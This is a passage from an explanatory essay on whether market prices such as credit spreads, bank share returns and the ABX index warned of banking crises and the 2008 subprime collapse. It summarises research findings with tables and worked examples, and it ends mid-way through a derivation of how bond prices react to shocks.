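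These spreads can't be compared directly across countries. A gap of 2 points may be alarming in a country whose index contains only solid companies, but normal in one whose index includes many risky railways. Krishnamurthy and Muir therefore divide each spread by that country's own average. If the usual spread is 1 point in one country and 4 points in another, spreads of 0.75 and 3 both become 0.75, or 25% below normal. They tested this method by forecasting the next year's growth in output per person. The undivided spreads were of little use, but after division, a spread one unit higher went with growth about 0.7 points lower. The figure was nearly the same in countries with high and low average spreads.

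The study found that spreads are unusually low in the five years before a crisis, and its summary puts them about 25% too low. The simplest comparison gives 20%, and a regression that allows for growth in lending and output gives 34%. Spreads were further below normal before severe crises (45%) than before mild ones (27%). Normally spreads are somewhat higher when lending has grown quickly, but in those five years the relationship reverses. Spreads then jump, reaching about 50% above average in the year after the crisis begins.

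This is hard to reconcile with models in which investors understand how fragile the banks have become, since spreads should then widen during the boom. But the 34% shortfall is only about a third of the normalised spread's standard deviation, which is about 100% of its average. The shortfall shows up in an average over some 40 crises, though nobody could have spotted it by looking at one country in one year.

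### Do low spreads forecast crises?

Because those averages start from known crises, Krishnamurthy and Muir also tested whether low spreads and fast lending growth predicted crises. For every country and year, they counted how many of the previous five years had a spread lower than expected from growth in lending and output, and how many had faster lending growth than usual. Countries where both counts were high were much more likely to have a crisis within the next five years. The combination gave a clearer signal than either count alone, and it didn't predict ordinary recessions.

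The result is weaker without hindsight. Krishnamurthy and Muir first judged whether a spread was "low" using the whole record, including later years, and estimated the effect of the combined signal at 1.95, about three times its standard error. When they built the signals only from data available at the time, the estimate fell to 1.04 with a standard error of 0.93, which could easily be chance. Even this version uses some hindsight, because the regression that links the signals to crises still uses all the years at once. In the published paper (*Journal of Finance*, 2025), they still report that spreads tend to drop before crises while lending accelerates. The evidence for that pattern is stronger than the evidence that an investor in, say, 1925 or 1985 could have used spreads to forecast a crisis.

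Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, got stronger results with a simpler rule. Using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, they looked for times when company borrowing and share prices, or household borrowing and house prices, had both grown unusually fast over three years. A crisis began within the next three years about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% when neither borrowing nor prices had grown fast. Because they started from the warnings rather than the crises, they could also measure the rate of false alarms, which was about six in ten.

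In both studies, prices help predict crises, but the warning signs are low spreads and soaring share prices, the reverse of what the efficient-markets hypothesis would lead one to expect. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, found something similar in the volatility of share prices, using data on up to 60 countries and up to 211 years. Long periods of unusually low volatility predict banking crises, though the level of volatility does not. Lending and bank borrowing also grow more in those periods, which suggests that people take more risk when markets are calm.

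*Credit-Market Sentiment and the Business Cycle* (López-Salido, Stein and Zakrajšek, 2015) uses American data to forecast how bond spreads will change over the next two years, based on how narrow they are and what share of new bonds comes from risky companies. It then uses the forecast change as a measure of optimism to predict economic growth. Between 1929 and 2015, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism went with a cumulative loss of 3.2 percentage points of growth in output per person over two years. The Great Depression strongly affects that figure, and between 1952 and 2015 the loss was 1.2 points.

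The first step is the important one because, if spreads widen predictably, either they were too narrow beforehand or investors had knowingly accepted a low return. López-Salido and his colleagues also found that similar measures for the stock market, such as Robert Shiller's ratio of prices to long-run earnings, do little to predict later economic activity. Krishnamurthy and Muir couldn't confirm that low spreads predict recessions in their longer international data, where low spreads are linked mainly to financial crises.

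### Bank shares after lending booms

Baron and Xiong measured a lending boom as the three-year rise in bank loans to households and companies as a share of GDP. They defined a crash as a quarter in which bank shares underperformed cash by 30% or more. The chance of a crash within three years is normally about 19%. It rises by 5.4 percentage points when lending growth is one standard deviation higher (about 3% of GDP a year in the pooled data).

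If shareholders had noticed this, the returns test implies they should have earned more on average, but they earned less. For each standard deviation of extra lending growth, the average excess return over the next three years was 11.4 points lower. The table gives the average after booms and slumps of various sizes.

| Lending growth, ranked against the country's own past | Observations | Average excess return over the next three years | *t*-statistic |
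|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5% | 25 | +28.3% | 3.6 |
| Lower half | 147 | +17.9% | 3.0 |
| Upper half | 169 | −7.5% | −0.8 |
| Top 10% | 38 | −24.0% | −2.4 |
| Top 5% | 19 | −37.3% | −2.5 |
| Top 2% | 11 | −56.1% | −2.9 |

The *t*-statistic is the average divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are hard to attribute to chance. The returns are logarithmic, so −37.3% corresponds to a loss of about 31% compared with cash.

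A negative average excess return is hard to explain by shareholders' greater willingness to take risks or expectation of rescues, since neither would lead them to accept less than they could earn on cash.

Bank shares did poorly after lending booms even when no crash followed, which suggests that shareholders were not just unlucky. If they had judged the risk correctly and then had more crashes than anyone could reasonably have expected, the shares would have been cheap, and the typical return, without a crash, should have been especially good. Baron and Xiong tested this with the median return, which a few crashes hardly affect. It fell by 7.7 points for each standard deviation increase in lending growth, about two-thirds of the fall in the average.

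Bank share prices also did not fall during the lending boom. In the years before lending growth peaked, bank shares earned about 8.5% a year more than cash, compared with a long-run average of 5.9%. The decline began on average around the peak and lasted just over three years.

### How much do 19 episodes prove?

The figure of −37.3% is less reliable than it looks. It rests on 19 observations, several from the same global crisis. To avoid counting the same return twice, Baron and Xiong used separate three-year periods, the first starting at the end of 1919. One period therefore begins at the end of 1928 and another at the end of 2006, just before the two worst crashes in the sample. Between 1950 and 2003, the 13 observations after the largest booms averaged −17.4%, so the other six must have averaged roughly −80%.

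Baron and Xiong also ran a more cautious test that counted each of the 19 historical episodes once, starting from the first quarter in which the boom passed the 5% threshold. (The number is 19 again by coincidence.) The average three-year return was −18.0%, with a *t*-statistic of −1.99. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a *t*-statistic at least that far from zero about 6% of the time.

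In their list of episodes, returns were negative after 12 of the 19 booms and positive after the other seven. Two Korean episodes, from 1994 and 1997, account for more than half of the total loss, and without them the average would be about −8%. The alarm went off in Spain at the start of 2004, but Spanish bank shares then beat cash by a wide margin for three years. In the United States it went off at the end of 1932, after most of the damage had been done.

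At their usual premium of 5.9% a year, shareholders would have earned about 18% more than cash over three years. Their average return after a boom was about 36 points lower than that, a gap of about four standard errors. They are therefore very unlikely to have received the normal premium, let alone a higher one for the extra danger. The evidence that the expected return was below zero is weaker, and that is the claim needed to rule out a greater willingness to take risks as the explanation. Both conclusions rest on the same few booms, so another century of data could change them.

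Evidence other than prices helps with the second claim. López-Salido and his colleagues describe a study of professional forecasters by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer. When spreads were low, the forecasters expected them to stay lower than they turned out to be, and when spreads were high they made the opposite mistake. People who knowingly accept a low return have no reason to make biased forecasts, so this points to mistaken beliefs. However, forecasters aren't necessarily the people who set prices, and some investors may have been too optimistic while others knowingly took the risk because their clients wanted higher yields.

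The results don't imply that a trader could easily have made money. In the first year after the largest booms, the average return was −9.4%, which could easily have been chance (*t* = −0.9). Lending growth alone explained less than 3% of the variation in one-year returns and about 13% in three-year returns. Someone who sold Spanish bank shares short in 2004 would have been ruined or fired well before 2008. Shleifer and Vishny described this problem of betting too early.

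### Months before the panic

Bank shares eventually fall before a crisis is visible to the public. For *Banking Crises without Panics* (2020), Baron, Verner and Xiong collected bank share prices for 46 countries from 1870 to 2016, many of them by hand from old newspapers. They also read contemporary and historical accounts to find the month each panic began, when depositors or other lenders suddenly withdrew money from much of the banking system.

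In 69 of the 93 crises with a panic and enough data, bank shares had fallen 30% from their peak before the panic began. The panic came first in 19 others. On average, the panic began seven and a half months after the 30% fall. By the month before the panic, shares had lost an average of 36%, more than half of their eventual loss.

Bonds reacted much later. When bank shares had fallen by 30%, the typical spread on bank debt had risen by only about half a percentage point, against an eventual 2.5 points. Spreads on other companies' bonds had hardly moved. In the American crisis of 2007–8, bank shares peaked in January 2007 and were down 30% by February 2008, while spreads stayed within a point of their normal level until September 2008. The bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers set off the panic that month. Between January and the week before it failed, its shares lost 67% relative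 to the market, while its bonds lost about 3%.

This fits Dang, Gorton and Holmström's theory of debt that nobody needs to examine, and expected rescues may also have kept bondholders calm. Both explanations imply that credit spreads are a poor early warning of trouble at banks in particular, and that a researcher who looked only at bonds would conclude that investors had noticed nothing.

The finding is consistent with the earlier work by Baron and Xiong, because the two studies look at different stages. Bank shares are overpriced while lending is growing. Once loans start to go bad, the shares fall, often gradually and over more than two years. A 30% fall is therefore a response to losses that have already begun, so it gives warning of the panic but little or no warning of the boom that caused it. In seven months, a central bank can make weak banks raise capital but can't undo five years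 of bad lending.

Falls in bank shares can also be false alarms. Baron, Verner and Xiong's timing test used a list of crises, so it shows how early shares fell when there was a panic but not how often a fall leads to one. Krishnamurthy and Muir compared that list, which relies partly on bank shares, with their own main list, which relies on bank runs and closures. Only a little over half of the crises on Baron, Verner and Xiong's list had a match on the other within five years. But even when bank shares fell by 30% in a year without a panic, output per person three years later was about 3% lower than it would otherwise have been.

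### Who decides when a crisis happened?

Nearly all of these studies depend on lists of crises that historians and economists compiled afterwards, and the lists disagree. *Salient Crises, Quiet Crises* (Baron, Verner and Xiong, 2019), an earlier draft of the same work, shows that the standard lists for Germany differ widely about which years count. The compilers know what happened next, so they are likely to remember a banking problem that led to a depression and forget one that passed quietly. They may also be quicker to call something a crisis if it followed an obvious boom. Either habit would make booms and low spreads look like better predictors than they were.

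Some entries are errors. Reinhart and Rogoff list a German banking crisis in 1977, but Baron and colleagues found no sign of unusual trouble in the newspapers of the time, and bank shares had fallen by only 12%. They dropped 53 episodes from the earlier lists and added 27 others, including a Belgian crisis in 1876 in which several banks failed and bank shares lost 37%.

The forecasting results depend heavily on which list of crises is used. When Krishnamurthy and Muir used the dates from Baron, Verner and Xiong, their combined signal of low spreads and fast lending had no power to predict crises. The estimated effect was 0.02, compared with 1.95 with their main list. It recovered to 1.80 when they kept only the crises that appear on both lists. They conclude that their signals predict banking panics rather than falls in bank shares. This is hard to reconcile with Baron and Xiong's finding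 that fast lending does predict crashes in bank shares. The two teams used different countries, years and definitions of a boom, and no one has fully explained why their findings differ.

The finding that spreads are low before crises holds up better. With the crisis dates from Baron, Verner and Xiong, the estimate is 32% instead of 34%, though less precise, and with Reinhart and Rogoff's later dates it shrinks to 17%. The test of returns on bank shares doesn't depend on crisis dates, because it starts from lending booms. It is therefore probably the best single piece of evidence that investors underrated the danger, despite the small number of episodes.

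Crises also come in waves, so there are few independent cases. The ten countries whose booms triggered Baron and Xiong's warning signal between 2004 and 2008 were part of one global boom, and many of the roughly 40 crises in Krishnamurthy and Muir's data happened at the same time as crises in other countries.

### Lending totals as a warning

Baron and Xiong conclude that market prices are of limited use for predicting financial crises, because prices don't reflect the risk until it is too late. They consider the growth of bank lending relative to the economy a more promising signal. Lending figures have the advantage of growing while the danger grows, whereas a spread or a share price depends on what investors believe about the danger.

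Prices are still useful when read alongside lending. Lending can grow because companies have good projects and want to borrow more, but then one would expect them to pay more for credit. If lending grows while spreads shrink, lenders have more likely become eager to lend. Similarly, Baron and Xiong found that fast lending growth predicted poor returns on bank shares mainly when the shares were also expensive relative to their dividends. In the most expensive fifth of cases, each standard deviation of lending growth was followed by a fall in three-year returns about 14 percentage points larger than in the cheapest fifth. Expensive shares on their own did not predict crashes.

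Hanson (2026), in slides published by the New York Fed, describes an emerging academic consensus that warning signs show an economy is vulnerable over the next few years but give little indication of when a crisis will start, because a crisis also needs a triggering event. *Monetary Policy, Inflation, and Crises* (2026) studies one possible trigger, a rise in interest rates after a period of cuts. The cuts are associated with more lending and risk-taking, and the later rises sharply reduce credit and asset prices.

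A regulator can use a warning like this even if it is usually false. Suppose that making banks hold more capital after a warning costs 0.2% of a year's output, and that the extra capital would save 3% of output if a crisis came. If 40% of warnings are correct, the average saving per warning is 1.2% of output, six times the cost. But the regulator would have to act while bank shares were rising and spreads were narrow, and bankers could cite both as evidence that nothing was wrong.

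## Mortgage securities before 2008: what investors knew and what prices showed

Records of American mortgage securities show much more about what investors believed when they bought a particular bond than averages over many crises do. Investment banks published loss forecasts, and from January 2006 dealers quoted a daily price for insuring the securities against default. We can therefore compare what people wrote about a slow-building risk with what they charged to bear it.

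### Loans that relied on rising house prices

Subprime mortgages were loans to people with poor credit records or limited incomes. By one measure, they made up about a quarter of new home-purchase loans in 2005 and 2006 (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009, *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*). Many carried a fixed interest rate for two years and a variable one for the next 28. Gorton argues that this design worked only if the house gained value, because the borrower was supposed to use the gain to refinance after a few years.

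Suppose a family borrows $180,000 to buy a house for $200,000, and a parent loses a job two years later. If prices have risen by 8% a year, the house is worth $233,000, and the family can sell it and repay the loan. If prices have fallen by 5% a year, it is worth $180,500, and a sale would leave the family about $10,000 short after a 6% commission. They will probably stop paying, and the lender will sell the house at a loss. Job losses usually hit a few families at a time, but a national fall in prices would leave nearly all recent buyers owing more than a sale would bring in.

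Analysts could see in local data that more borrowers were behind on payments where house prices had risen less. In April 2006 one bank's analysts pointed to Greeley, Colorado, where house prices had risen only 6% since borrowers took out their loans and 20% of them were behind on payments. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen 88% and only 2% were behind.

### Cutting a pool into tranches

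Lenders made about $1.2 trillion of subprime loans in 2005 and 2006, and banks turned 80% of them into mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds funded by borrowers' payments on a pool of home loans. Banks divide these bonds into tranches. Losses on the pool fall first on the lowest tranche, then on the next one up, and reach the AAA tranches only when all the others are gone. *Revisiting Subprime Pricing Irrationality During the Global Financial Crisis* (Saleuddin and Jansson, 2021) lists the tranches of a $2.6 billion deal that Morgan Stanley arranged in 2006, and the table shows five of them.

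| Rating at issue | Pool losses that lower tranches absorb first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AAA (last to be repaid) | 18.7% | Partly repaid, rated close to default |
| AA | 12.5% | Worthless by August 2009 |
| A | 7.6% | Worthless by February 2009 |
| BBB | 3.8% | Worthless by September 2008 |
| BBB-minus | 2.8% | Worthless by August 2008 |

The BBB-minus tranche was only 1% of the pool, so it could go from unharmed to worthless while losses on the pool rose by one percentage point. The lower tranches could survive somewhat larger losses than the table suggests, because borrowers paid more interest than the bondholders were due, and the surplus covered some of the defaults.

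### What the data of 2004 could have predicted

Gerardi and colleagues split the rise in foreclosures into two parts:

change in foreclosures = sensitivity of foreclosures to house prices × change in house prices

Investors could have been wrong about either. To test the first, the study fitted standard default models to data ending in 2004, then gave them the house prices that followed. One model used Massachusetts property records, which follow each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. Fitted to data from 2000 to 2004, it predicted about 85% of the foreclosures that occurred by the end of 2007 among people who bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63% among those who bought in 2005. This accuracy is surprising because hardly anyone in the 2000–04 data owed more than their house was worth, so the model had to extrapolate from owners with a lot of equity to owners with none.

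The same model did worse with data from 1990 onwards, although those years included a real fall in Massachusetts house prices. It predicted a little over half of the foreclosures among 2004 buyers and a third among 2005 buyers. Gerardi and colleagues trace the difference mainly to how risky subprime buyers looked in each period. An analyst in 2005 couldn't have known which period would work better, and one who wanted a comforting answer could have chosen the period that gave one.

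The industry's usual data also understated the risk because they tracked loans instead of homeowners. A family that refinanced twice and then lost its home counted as two repaid loans and one default. Models based on these data would still have predicted a sharp rise in defaults if house prices fell, though a smaller one than occurred.

Most bank analysts understood this sensitivity. The charts made by the analysts who compared Greeley and Bakersfield implied that if house prices fell 20%, 35% of borrowers would fall behind and the pools would lose 4% within two years. The actual figures for a set of securities from late 2005 were 39% and 4.27%. The rating agency Standard & Poor's was the exception. In September 2005 it considered a scenario in which house prices fell 30% for half of a pool and 10% for the rest. It predicted losses of 5.8% and concluded that no tranche rated investment grade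 (BBB-minus or above) would be in trouble. Analysts at one bank replied that losses in that scenario would be more than twice as high.

### A 5% chance of meltdown

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers published loss forecasts for a pool of new subprime loans under five house-price scenarios, with a probability for each. Foote, Gerardi and Willen reproduced them in 2012. In the last column of this table, the probability of the worst scenario is raised to 25% and the other probabilities are reduced in proportion.

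| Scenario | House prices | Loss on the pool | Lehman's probability | With a 25% chance of meltdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% a year | 1.4% | 15% | 11.8% |
| Moderately aggressive | +8% a year | 3.2% | 15% | 11.8% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 5.6% | 50% | 39.5% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then +5% a year | 11.1% | 15% | 11.8% |
| Meltdown | −5% a year for three years, then +5% a year | 17.1% | 5% | 25% |
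| **Expected loss** | | | **6.0%** | **8.3%** |

The expected loss with Lehman's probabilities is

0.15 × 1.4 + 0.15 × 3.2 + 0.50 × 5.6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1 = 6.0%

Making the meltdown scenario five times as likely raises the pool's expected loss by only 2.3 percentage points, because the pool already loses 5.6% in the base scenario. An investor who looked at the whole pool might not have found that increase alarming.

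The effect on individual tranches is much larger. Lehman's analysts expected the pessimistic scenario to wipe out the lowest-rated tranches and the meltdown to cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated. The chance of losing everything on one of the lowest tranches therefore rises from 20% with Lehman's probabilities to 37% with the new ones. For a middle tranche that fails only in a meltdown, the chance rises from 5% to 25%. Investors in these tranches were in effect betting that a national fall in house prices was unlikely.

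House prices then fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 analysts put the losses on similar pools at about 22%. One such outcome can't show that 5% was a foolish estimate of the scenario's probability in 2005, but it makes an estimate of 25% five times as credible, relative to 5%, as it was before.

The optimistic half of the table provides better evidence. The economist Robert Shiller calculated that American house prices grew by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. Yet Lehman's analysts gave a 30% chance that prices would grow by 8% a year or more for the life of the pool. Analysts at another bank wrote in December 2005 that a national decline seemed remote, as prices hadn't fallen over a full year since at least 1972. A third bank's analysts had already pointed out that this was true only if prices weren't adjusted for inflation. In their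 updates on house prices, analysts at a fourth bank reported signs of "stabilization" every month from December 2006 to March 2007, wrote "Near the bottom" in September 2007, and began November's update with "UGLY!"

### Who saw it coming

Some people warned in public. The investment firm Corriente Capital Management collected examples, including an August 2004 description of a housing mania by David Rosenberg, Merrill Lynch's North American economist. At the Swiss bank UBS, Tom Zimmerman gave a 2005 presentation subtitled "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices". In *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally*, a memoir published by stories.finance, a former colleague recalls that in February 2007 Zimmerman named six BBB-minus bonds he expected to default. The memoir puts the trading floor's losses at $45 billion, so UBS evidently didn't act on his warnings.

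Researchers have studied whole groups to avoid selecting people in hindsight. *Anticipating the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Adebambo, Brockman and Yan, 2015) compares how three groups treated financial and other shares from 2006 to 2008. Between June 2007 and December 2008, financial shares lost nearly 60% on average and other shares less than 40%.

Throughout the three years, institutional investors owned a share of financial firms that was about a quarter smaller than their share of other firms. Adebambo and colleagues see this as a sign of awareness of the risk, but the gap already existed at the start of 2006 and hardly changed, so it may reflect a standing preference. Their evidence on trading is more convincing. Institutions that traded often, and those with the best past returns, showed some ability to anticipate the crisis. Stock analysts also rated financial firms lower than other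 firms in every month, but the evidence that they downgraded financial firms more often as the crisis approached is weak.

Managers of financial firms showed no awareness of the risk in their share trading. In every half-year, their net purchases of their own companies' shares were higher than those of managers in other industries, and in half of those periods they bought more than they sold. Managers may buy shares out of loyalty or to impress investors, so their private decisions are more informative. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2013) studied the home purchases of mid-level staff in the mortgage securities business. They took names from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in 2006 and traced the purchases in public records. They compared these staff with lawyers who didn't specialise in property and stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders.

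Between 2004 and 2006, the securitisation staff bought second homes and moved to more expensive houses more often than the comparison groups, especially in southern California, where the boom was larger. People who knew a crash was coming would have sold second homes, or at least not bought more. The staff's property investments also did significantly worse than the comparison groups'. Large bonuses could explain some of the purchases, so the stock analysts, who worked for similar firms, are a useful comparison. Cheng and colleagues can't rule out that some staff hedged privately, for example by betting against housebuilders' shares.

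The losses of banks and their executives also favour the theory of neglected risks over the idea that insiders knowingly left the losses to others. Foote and his co-authors note that six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at the investment bank Bear Stearns had put their own money into two of its funds that collapsed in 2007. The evidence also weakens the hope that prices will warn of such risks by reflecting what the best-informed people know, because these people were buying.

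### The ABX index

Subprime securities rarely changed hands, and when they did the price was private. Traders began using standard credit default swaps on them in 2005. On 19 January 2006 a group of dealers launched the ABX, an index of the prices of these swaps. In *The ABX*, Fender and Scheicher (2008) explain how the index works. Each series covers 20 securities issued in the previous half-year, with separate indices for five tranches rated from AAA to BBB-minus. The buyer of protection pays a fixed yearly fee, and the seller pays whatever the tranches lose. If the index stands at 100, the buyer pays only the fee. If it falls to 62, a new buyer must also pay 38% of the amount insured at the start, so anyone who bought at 100 can sell the contract for a profit of 38%.

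The first series covered securities from the second half of 2005. Insuring its BBB-minus tranches cost 2.67% of the insured amount a year, and insuring its AAA tranches cost 0.18%. If a BBB-minus tranche lasts about five years and either survives or loses everything, a 2.67% fee implies about a one-in-eight chance of total loss. The Lehman report, which covered loans of about the same age, implied a 20% chance for the lowest-rated tranches. If those included BBB-minus, the insurance was cheap even for somebody who accepted Lehman's optimistic probabilities. Somebody who put the chance of meltdown at 25% should have been willing to pay about 9% a year.

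| Date | House prices and markets | ABX indices |
|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | House prices still rising, though more slowly than in 2005 | Trading starts |
| Spring to mid-2006 | Price growth collapses and house prices peak | BBB index for late-2005 securities flat |
| End of 2006 | Investors get figures showing that prices fell in the third quarter | Still flat |
| 27 February 2007 | First large bank write-downs on subprime loans this month | BBB-minus index for late-2006 securities at 62.25 |
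| June 2007 | The two Bear Stearns funds report enormous losses | The same index at 62.12, BBB for late-2005 securities about 94, AAA close to 100 |
| August 2007 | Panic in credit markets | BBB falls sharply, first signs of trouble in AAA |
| December 2007 | Banks write down mortgage securities | AAA at about 93 for late-2005 securities and 87 for early-2006 ones |
| June 2008 | Three months before Lehman's bankruptcy | BBB for late-2005 securities at about 9.6 |

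The February and June 2007 figures for the BBB-minus index come from Bloomberg reports quoted in Ritholtz (2007), *How Might Subprime Issues Unravel?*

Prices of the lowest tranches of the newest securities therefore fell about six months before the panic, but about eight months after house prices had peaked. The BBB index for the older securities started to slip at around the same time, but was still at 94 two months before the panic. The AAA indices gave no warning of the panic, but about a year's warning of Lehman's failure. American bank shares peaked in January 2007, at about the same time as the lowest tranches began to fall.

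The low-rated indices look better when judged against the losses themselves. The index for BBB-minus tranches plunged in February 2007, eighteen months before the BBB-minus tranche of the Morgan Stanley deal became worthless in August 2008. In that sense traders did anticipate the losses. But lenders had made the bad loans in 2005 and 2006, when the insurance still cost very little, so the plunge came too late to prevent those loans.

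### Did the index create the panic?

The ABX index is central to Gorton's account of the panic. Even the dealers who built the chain of subprime securities didn't know where all the risk had gone. The index gave everyone a common price for the first time and let people who expected losses bet on them. When the price fell in 2007, everybody could see that subprime securities were losing value but couldn't tell who held them, and the panic followed.

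The argument explains the suddenness of the panic well, but it explains the timing of the price falls less well. If prices had stayed high because investors had no way to bet against subprime loans, the index should have dropped soon after it opened. Instead, the BBB index barely moved during its first year and fell only after investors had seen house prices decline and borrowers fall behind on their payments.

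Foote and his co-authors also dispute how opaque the securities were. Issuers published each loan's payment record every month, and investors could buy software that calculated how any loss on a pool would affect each tranche. The documents for Abacus, a deal Goldman Sachs put together in 2007, listed every bond whose default the deal insured, with its identification number. That list, dated the day before the index hit 62.25, included the BBB tranche of the Morgan Stanley deal described above.

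Both accounts could be right about different things. A diligent investor could estimate what a security would lose if house prices fell, but couldn't find out how many such securities another bank held. Investors could already estimate those losses in 2005, so an inability to do so can't be why prices stayed high. The simpler explanation is that most investors didn't expect house prices to fall.

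### The people who bet against it

John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages, bought protection on billions of dollars of subprime securities in 2006 and 2007 and made $15 billion. He and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini saw from public data that house prices had risen by 1.4% a year after inflation between 1975 and 2000, and by more than 7% a year over the next five years. They concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their trend, although the two growth rates alone imply a fall of only about a quarter. Michael Burry, a doctor turned investor, made almost $1 billion by reading the prospectuses and buying insurance against losses on the worst mortgage pools he could find.

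The trade was very profitable. Someone who insured the BBB-minus tranche of the Morgan Stanley deal in July 2006, at the index's annual fee of 2.42 per 100 insured, would have paid about 5 by August 2008 and collected 100. Few people tried it, partly because those who bet early had to pay fees throughout 2006 without any gain. Potential clients were lukewarm about Paulson, and one observed that the biggest names in mortgages were far more positive about subprime. Michael Lewis recounts in *The Big Short* (2010) that Burry's clients wanted their money back before the bets paid off, but he stopped them from withdrawing it.

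Paulson also needed someone to take the other side of his bet. In the Abacus deal he bet against the bonds, while the banks IKB and ABN Amro bet that they would pay. American regulators later accused Goldman of not disclosing that he had helped choose the bonds. But the buyers could check the list of bonds, and a public index already priced similar ones well below face value.

### Why the AAA tranches looked safe

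*Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (Manuel Adelino, 2009) tested whether the yields on new mortgage-backed securities predicted downgrades and defaults better than ratings alone. They did for tranches below AAA. When two of these had the same rating, the one with the higher yield was more likely to be downgraded or default, so its buyers had noticed some of the difference in risk. Yields at issue had no such predictive power for AAA tranches. Buyers of the lower tranches therefore passed the exposure test, but AAA buyers, who supplied most of the money, did not. The cheap insurance on BBB-minus tranches suggests that even the buyers who passed charged too little.

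AAA buyers may have had little reason to look closely, as Dang, Gorton and Holmström's theory of debt predicts. By 2010, investors had lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA mortgage-backed securities issued in 2006. But banks also pooled 90 to 100 lower-rated tranches from different deals and cut the pool into tranches again, creating collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Investors lost money on about 90% of the AAA tranches of CDOs issued in 2006 and made of mortgage securities.

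For example, suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB tranches, each with a 20% chance of becoming worthless, and its AAA tranche loses money only if more than 35 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the AAA tranche has less than a one in 5,000 chance of losing money. But if all the tranches depend on national house prices and fail together, the chance is 20%.

Foote and his co-authors explain that the analysts who rated CDOs worked separately from those who studied mortgages. The CDO analysts estimated how often BBB tranches would fail together from past market data, including the price of default insurance on individual tranches. Those prices came from years when house prices rose, so the tranches' failures seemed almost unrelated. Market prices that failed to reflect the danger also helped make it worse, because they led analysts to give AAA ratings to CDOs that didn't deserve them.

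Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford made a more general criticism in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009). A rating describes how likely a bond is to default, but not when. Suppose two bonds each have a 2% chance of losing 60. If the first defaults at random times, it is worth 95.00 at a safe rate of 4%, as before. If the second defaults only in a catastrophe, when an extra dollar is worth four times as much as usual, the expected loss of 1.2 counts as 4.8 and the bond is worth 91.54. Investors who rely on ratings will pay the same for both, and banks will then sell those investors as many of the second kind as they can.

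Coval and his colleagues tested the pricing of tranches of a corporate debt index, not of mortgage securities. They used the prices of long-dated options on American shares to work out how much investors would pay for protection against a market collapse. The safest tranches paid far less than option trades with similar risk, so by this standard they were heavily overpriced.

Pierre Collin-Dufresne, Robert Goldstein and Fan Yang replied in 2012 that the model had to allow for defaults caused by trouble at a single company, a risk they estimated from short- and long-term credit spreads. The more of the total risk comes from individual companies, the less remains for the mass defaults that would hurt the safest tranches. With this change, their model closely matched the pre-crisis prices of all the tranches. During the crisis, it could match the prices of the safest ones only by adding the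 possibility of a catastrophic jump. The reply greatly weakens the claim that these tranches were overpriced compared with options, but it can't show that either price was right, since traders in both markets may have overlooked the same catastrophe.

### Did the index fall too far?

After August 2007, critics complained that the AAA indices were too low. Ng, Mollenkamp and Patterson (2007), in *A 'Subprime' Gauge, in Many Ways?*, reported that analysts at the bank Wachovia had calculated that the AAA price in December implied a loss of about 49% on the subprime pools of 2006, as if every borrower defaulted and lenders recovered half of the money. Most Wall Street analysts expected losses of 10% to 15%. Those forecasts proved too low, since even the better loans of 2005 were heading for about 22%, but 49% was still extreme. Stanton and Wallace (2011), in *The Bear's Lair*, concluded that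 AAA prices during the crisis didn't fit any reasonable assumption about defaults.

One reason is that nearly everyone was trading in the same direction. Banks bought protection to hedge their mortgages, and hedge funds bought it to bet on further falls. Only $3 billion to $4 billion changed hands each day, so a few large trades could move the price. In *The pricing of subprime mortgage risk in good times and bad*, Fender and Scheicher (2009) found that housing news still moved the lower-rated indices, while the AA and AAA indices reacted more to general financial market conditions. Fear and the difficulty of trading therefore explain much of the fall in the safest tranches. As the theory of limits to arbitrage predicts, a buyer with spare cash and no need to sell could have earned a high return.

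But a low price can also reflect a risk premium. Collin-Dufresne (2009), in *Discussion of “The Bear’s lair”*, suggested that lenders would recover little from foreclosed houses just when investors were suffering most, and that buyers would demand a large discount for this risk. The 49% is a price-implied loss, which includes any such discount, so comparing it directly with analysts' forecasts exaggerates the error.

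The dispute mattered because banks used the index to value their holdings. UBS said in October 2007 that it didn't use the index because it was too hard to trade, but consulted it in December before writing off another $10 billion. Hatzius (2008) warned of a circle in which analysts forecast losses from market prices and traders then set prices from those forecasts.

Saleuddin and Jansson defend the index, finding that measures of the mortgage market's health explained a substantial part of its movements between 2007 and 2013, and that selling in 2008 and 2009 was far from indiscriminate. They are clearly right about the lower tranches. A price of 9.6 for BBB tranches in June 2008 looked catastrophic, and the BBB tranche of the Morgan Stanley deal was worthless by September. The AAA record is harder to judge. The index's AAA tranches were among the last to be repaid, so they were riskier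 than most. A senior tranche can also avoid formal default for decades, even when the remaining loans clearly can't repay it, so the low count of losses by 2010 may be incomplete. The Morgan Stanley tranches don't reach their final repayment date until 2036.

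## Daily prices around four shocks: 1914, 1939, 2020 and 2023

The ABX gave traders a daily price for a single risk. Most catastrophes have no such index, but bond and share price records go back much further. Researchers can compare them with a timeline of the news to see how much value exposed assets lost before a shock and how much they lost when it came.

Suppose a bond loses 60 if war breaks out and nothing otherwise, and ignore interest and the risk premium. If buyers put the chance of war at *p*, they have already taken 60*p* off the price. When war becomes certain, the price drops by the rest:

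final fall = (1 − *p*) × 60

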